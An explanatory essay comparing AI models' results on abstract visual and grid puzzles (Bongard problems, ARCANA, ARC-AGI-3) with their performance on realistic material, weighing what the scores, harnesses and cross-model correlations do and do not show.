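More varied pictures made the concept easier to find. If all six pictures show trees, "nature" and "green" fit as well as "vertical" does. InternVL2.5 chose correctly from 16 options 50% of the time on the least varied third of the problems and 62% on the most varied third. In a version of the test with more varied images, DeepSeek-R1's score for sorting new images based on descriptions rose to 70%.

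Seeing was evidently a large obstacle for these models, but neither study shows how much of the failure was due to poor reasoning. A better test would give the models descriptions written by people, with plenty of relevant and irrelevant detail. If the models still couldn't find the concept, poor vision would not be the cause. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

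### From melting ice to coloured cells

A test can also combine the two kinds of material by basing grid puzzles on relations from everyday life. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents 200 puzzles in the ARC format, inspired by things such as burning candles, pulleys and cats. The puzzles are meant to test "far" analogy, in which two situations look very different but share the same relations.

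In one task, teal cells stand for ice, red cells for hot water and blue cells for cold water. Ice melts only if it touches hot water, and both then become cold water. The total amount stays the same, so three teal cells and four red ones would become seven blue ones. The solver sees only the coloured grids, without any mention of ice or water.

Eighty undergraduates each worked on some of the tasks, with one attempt per test grid. They gave exactly the right grid 58% of the time, or 69% if the marker ignored slips that didn't affect the rule. For 93.5% of the tasks, at least two people found an exact solution, so most of the tasks make sense to people. The models had up to 12 attempts at each task, and Chen and colleagues counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

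| Solver | Exactly right | Right apart from small slips |
|---|---|---|
| People, one attempt | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 48.3% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2% | 43.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2% | 8.6% |

The extra attempts favoured the models, so with equal attempts GPT 5.2 would probably have been more than ten points behind people. Chen and colleagues left each model at its default reasoning setting, which may explain some of the differences between models. Newer models have since replaced all four. One team member marked all the answers, so nobody has checked whether another marker would agree.

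It is also unclear how far the puzzles test knowledge of the real world. One task represents Kepler's second law, that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Only one of six people solved it, but a solver can get it right by noticing that the purple area stays the same size, without thinking of planets. A correct grid therefore doesn't show that the solver made the intended analogy.

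Chen and colleagues looked for the analogies directly by asking people what each task reminded them of. Those who named a suitable analogy were more likely to have the right answer (a correlation of 0.39). But people could describe the analogy after solving the task, so the solution may have suggested it.

The models showed a similar pattern on the pulley tasks. Gemini named the right analogy on every task and solved 67% of them, while GPT 5.2 never named it and solved none. Categories like this one average fewer than six tasks.

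Chen and colleagues also built a Copycat-inspired system in which language models propose several analogies, turn them into programs and revise the programs that fail. It solved 9 of 17 especially hard tasks. Because the system added repeated revision as well as analogies, the result doesn't show how much the analogies helped.

ARCANA gives some evidence that models of that generation had trouble with grid rules based on everyday relations. But its puzzles are still grids, so a high score would not show that a system could recognise the same relations in a kitchen or a physics laboratory.

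### A solved conjecture and a low puzzle score

The Bongard results suggest that failure on artificial material can carry over to realistic material. But GPT-5.6 Sol's low puzzle score was a poor guide to what it could do elsewhere. According to OpenAI, Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 but solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. It also beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after Sol's training data ended.

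Sol's score was low in large part because the harness discarded its earlier reasoning. But even with better memory, Sol, which had solved a research problem, was less efficient at these games than the average human tester, by OpenAI's estimate.

The two achievements are hard to compare because people judge them differently. A proof is a success even if a hundred attempts failed first, whereas ARC-AGI-3 averages over many games and lowers the score for unnecessary moves. With a conjecture, the solver also knows exactly what to prove, and mathematicians have usually written a great deal about the surrounding field. The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to discover even the goal. Sol could therefore be excellent at finding proofs and mediocre at exploring an unfamiliar game in few moves.

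That counts against the simplest idea of general ability, that a single quantity determines how well a system does at everything. It doesn't rule out a general ability that contributes to both tasks, alongside more specific ones such as exploration and memory. One solved conjecture is also weak evidence of how often Sol can solve such problems.

The contrast did not last long. GPT-6 Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, and in October 2026 OpenAI published a broad range of new mathematical results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits these results to an internal model, so they can't be paired with a public model's puzzle score.

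### Do the scores rise and fall together?

A more systematic approach is to test many models on both kinds of material and check whether the same models do well on both. Małkiński and colleagues published counts that allow a small version of this test, with eight models. When the models described each picture first, the number of Bongard's drawn problems that each model solved correlated at 0.91 with its score on Bongard-RWR and at 0.78 with its score on the everyday scenes of Bongard-OpenWorld.

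These high figures come mostly from differences between the commercial models and the smaller open ones, most of which did badly on every set. Among the four commercial models alone, the correlation between drawings and everyday scenes was −0.80. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the most drawings (21) but the fewest everyday scenes (32), and GPT-4 Turbo did the reverse (15 and 57). Four models are far too few to show that the two abilities conflict, but they do show that a strong correlation across all models may not help someone choose between the best ones.

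Larger comparisons would have the same problem if they mixed old and new models. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests have little in common.

The choice of harness could also change any correlation between puzzle scores and mathematical ability, because the researcher would have to choose which of Sol's scores to use. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, far above Sol's official score but below what Sol scored on the public games with better memory. Chollet accepts such general-purpose settings as long as testers clearly report them and their cost, but acknowledges that they can make comparisons between companies less equal.

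A fairer study would take models released at about the same time, with similar access to their earlier reasoning, and compare them on one concept at a time. If the models that best recognise "vertical" in drawings also best recognise it in photographs, a tester could use the drawings to predict which model will better recognise that concept in realistic pictures.
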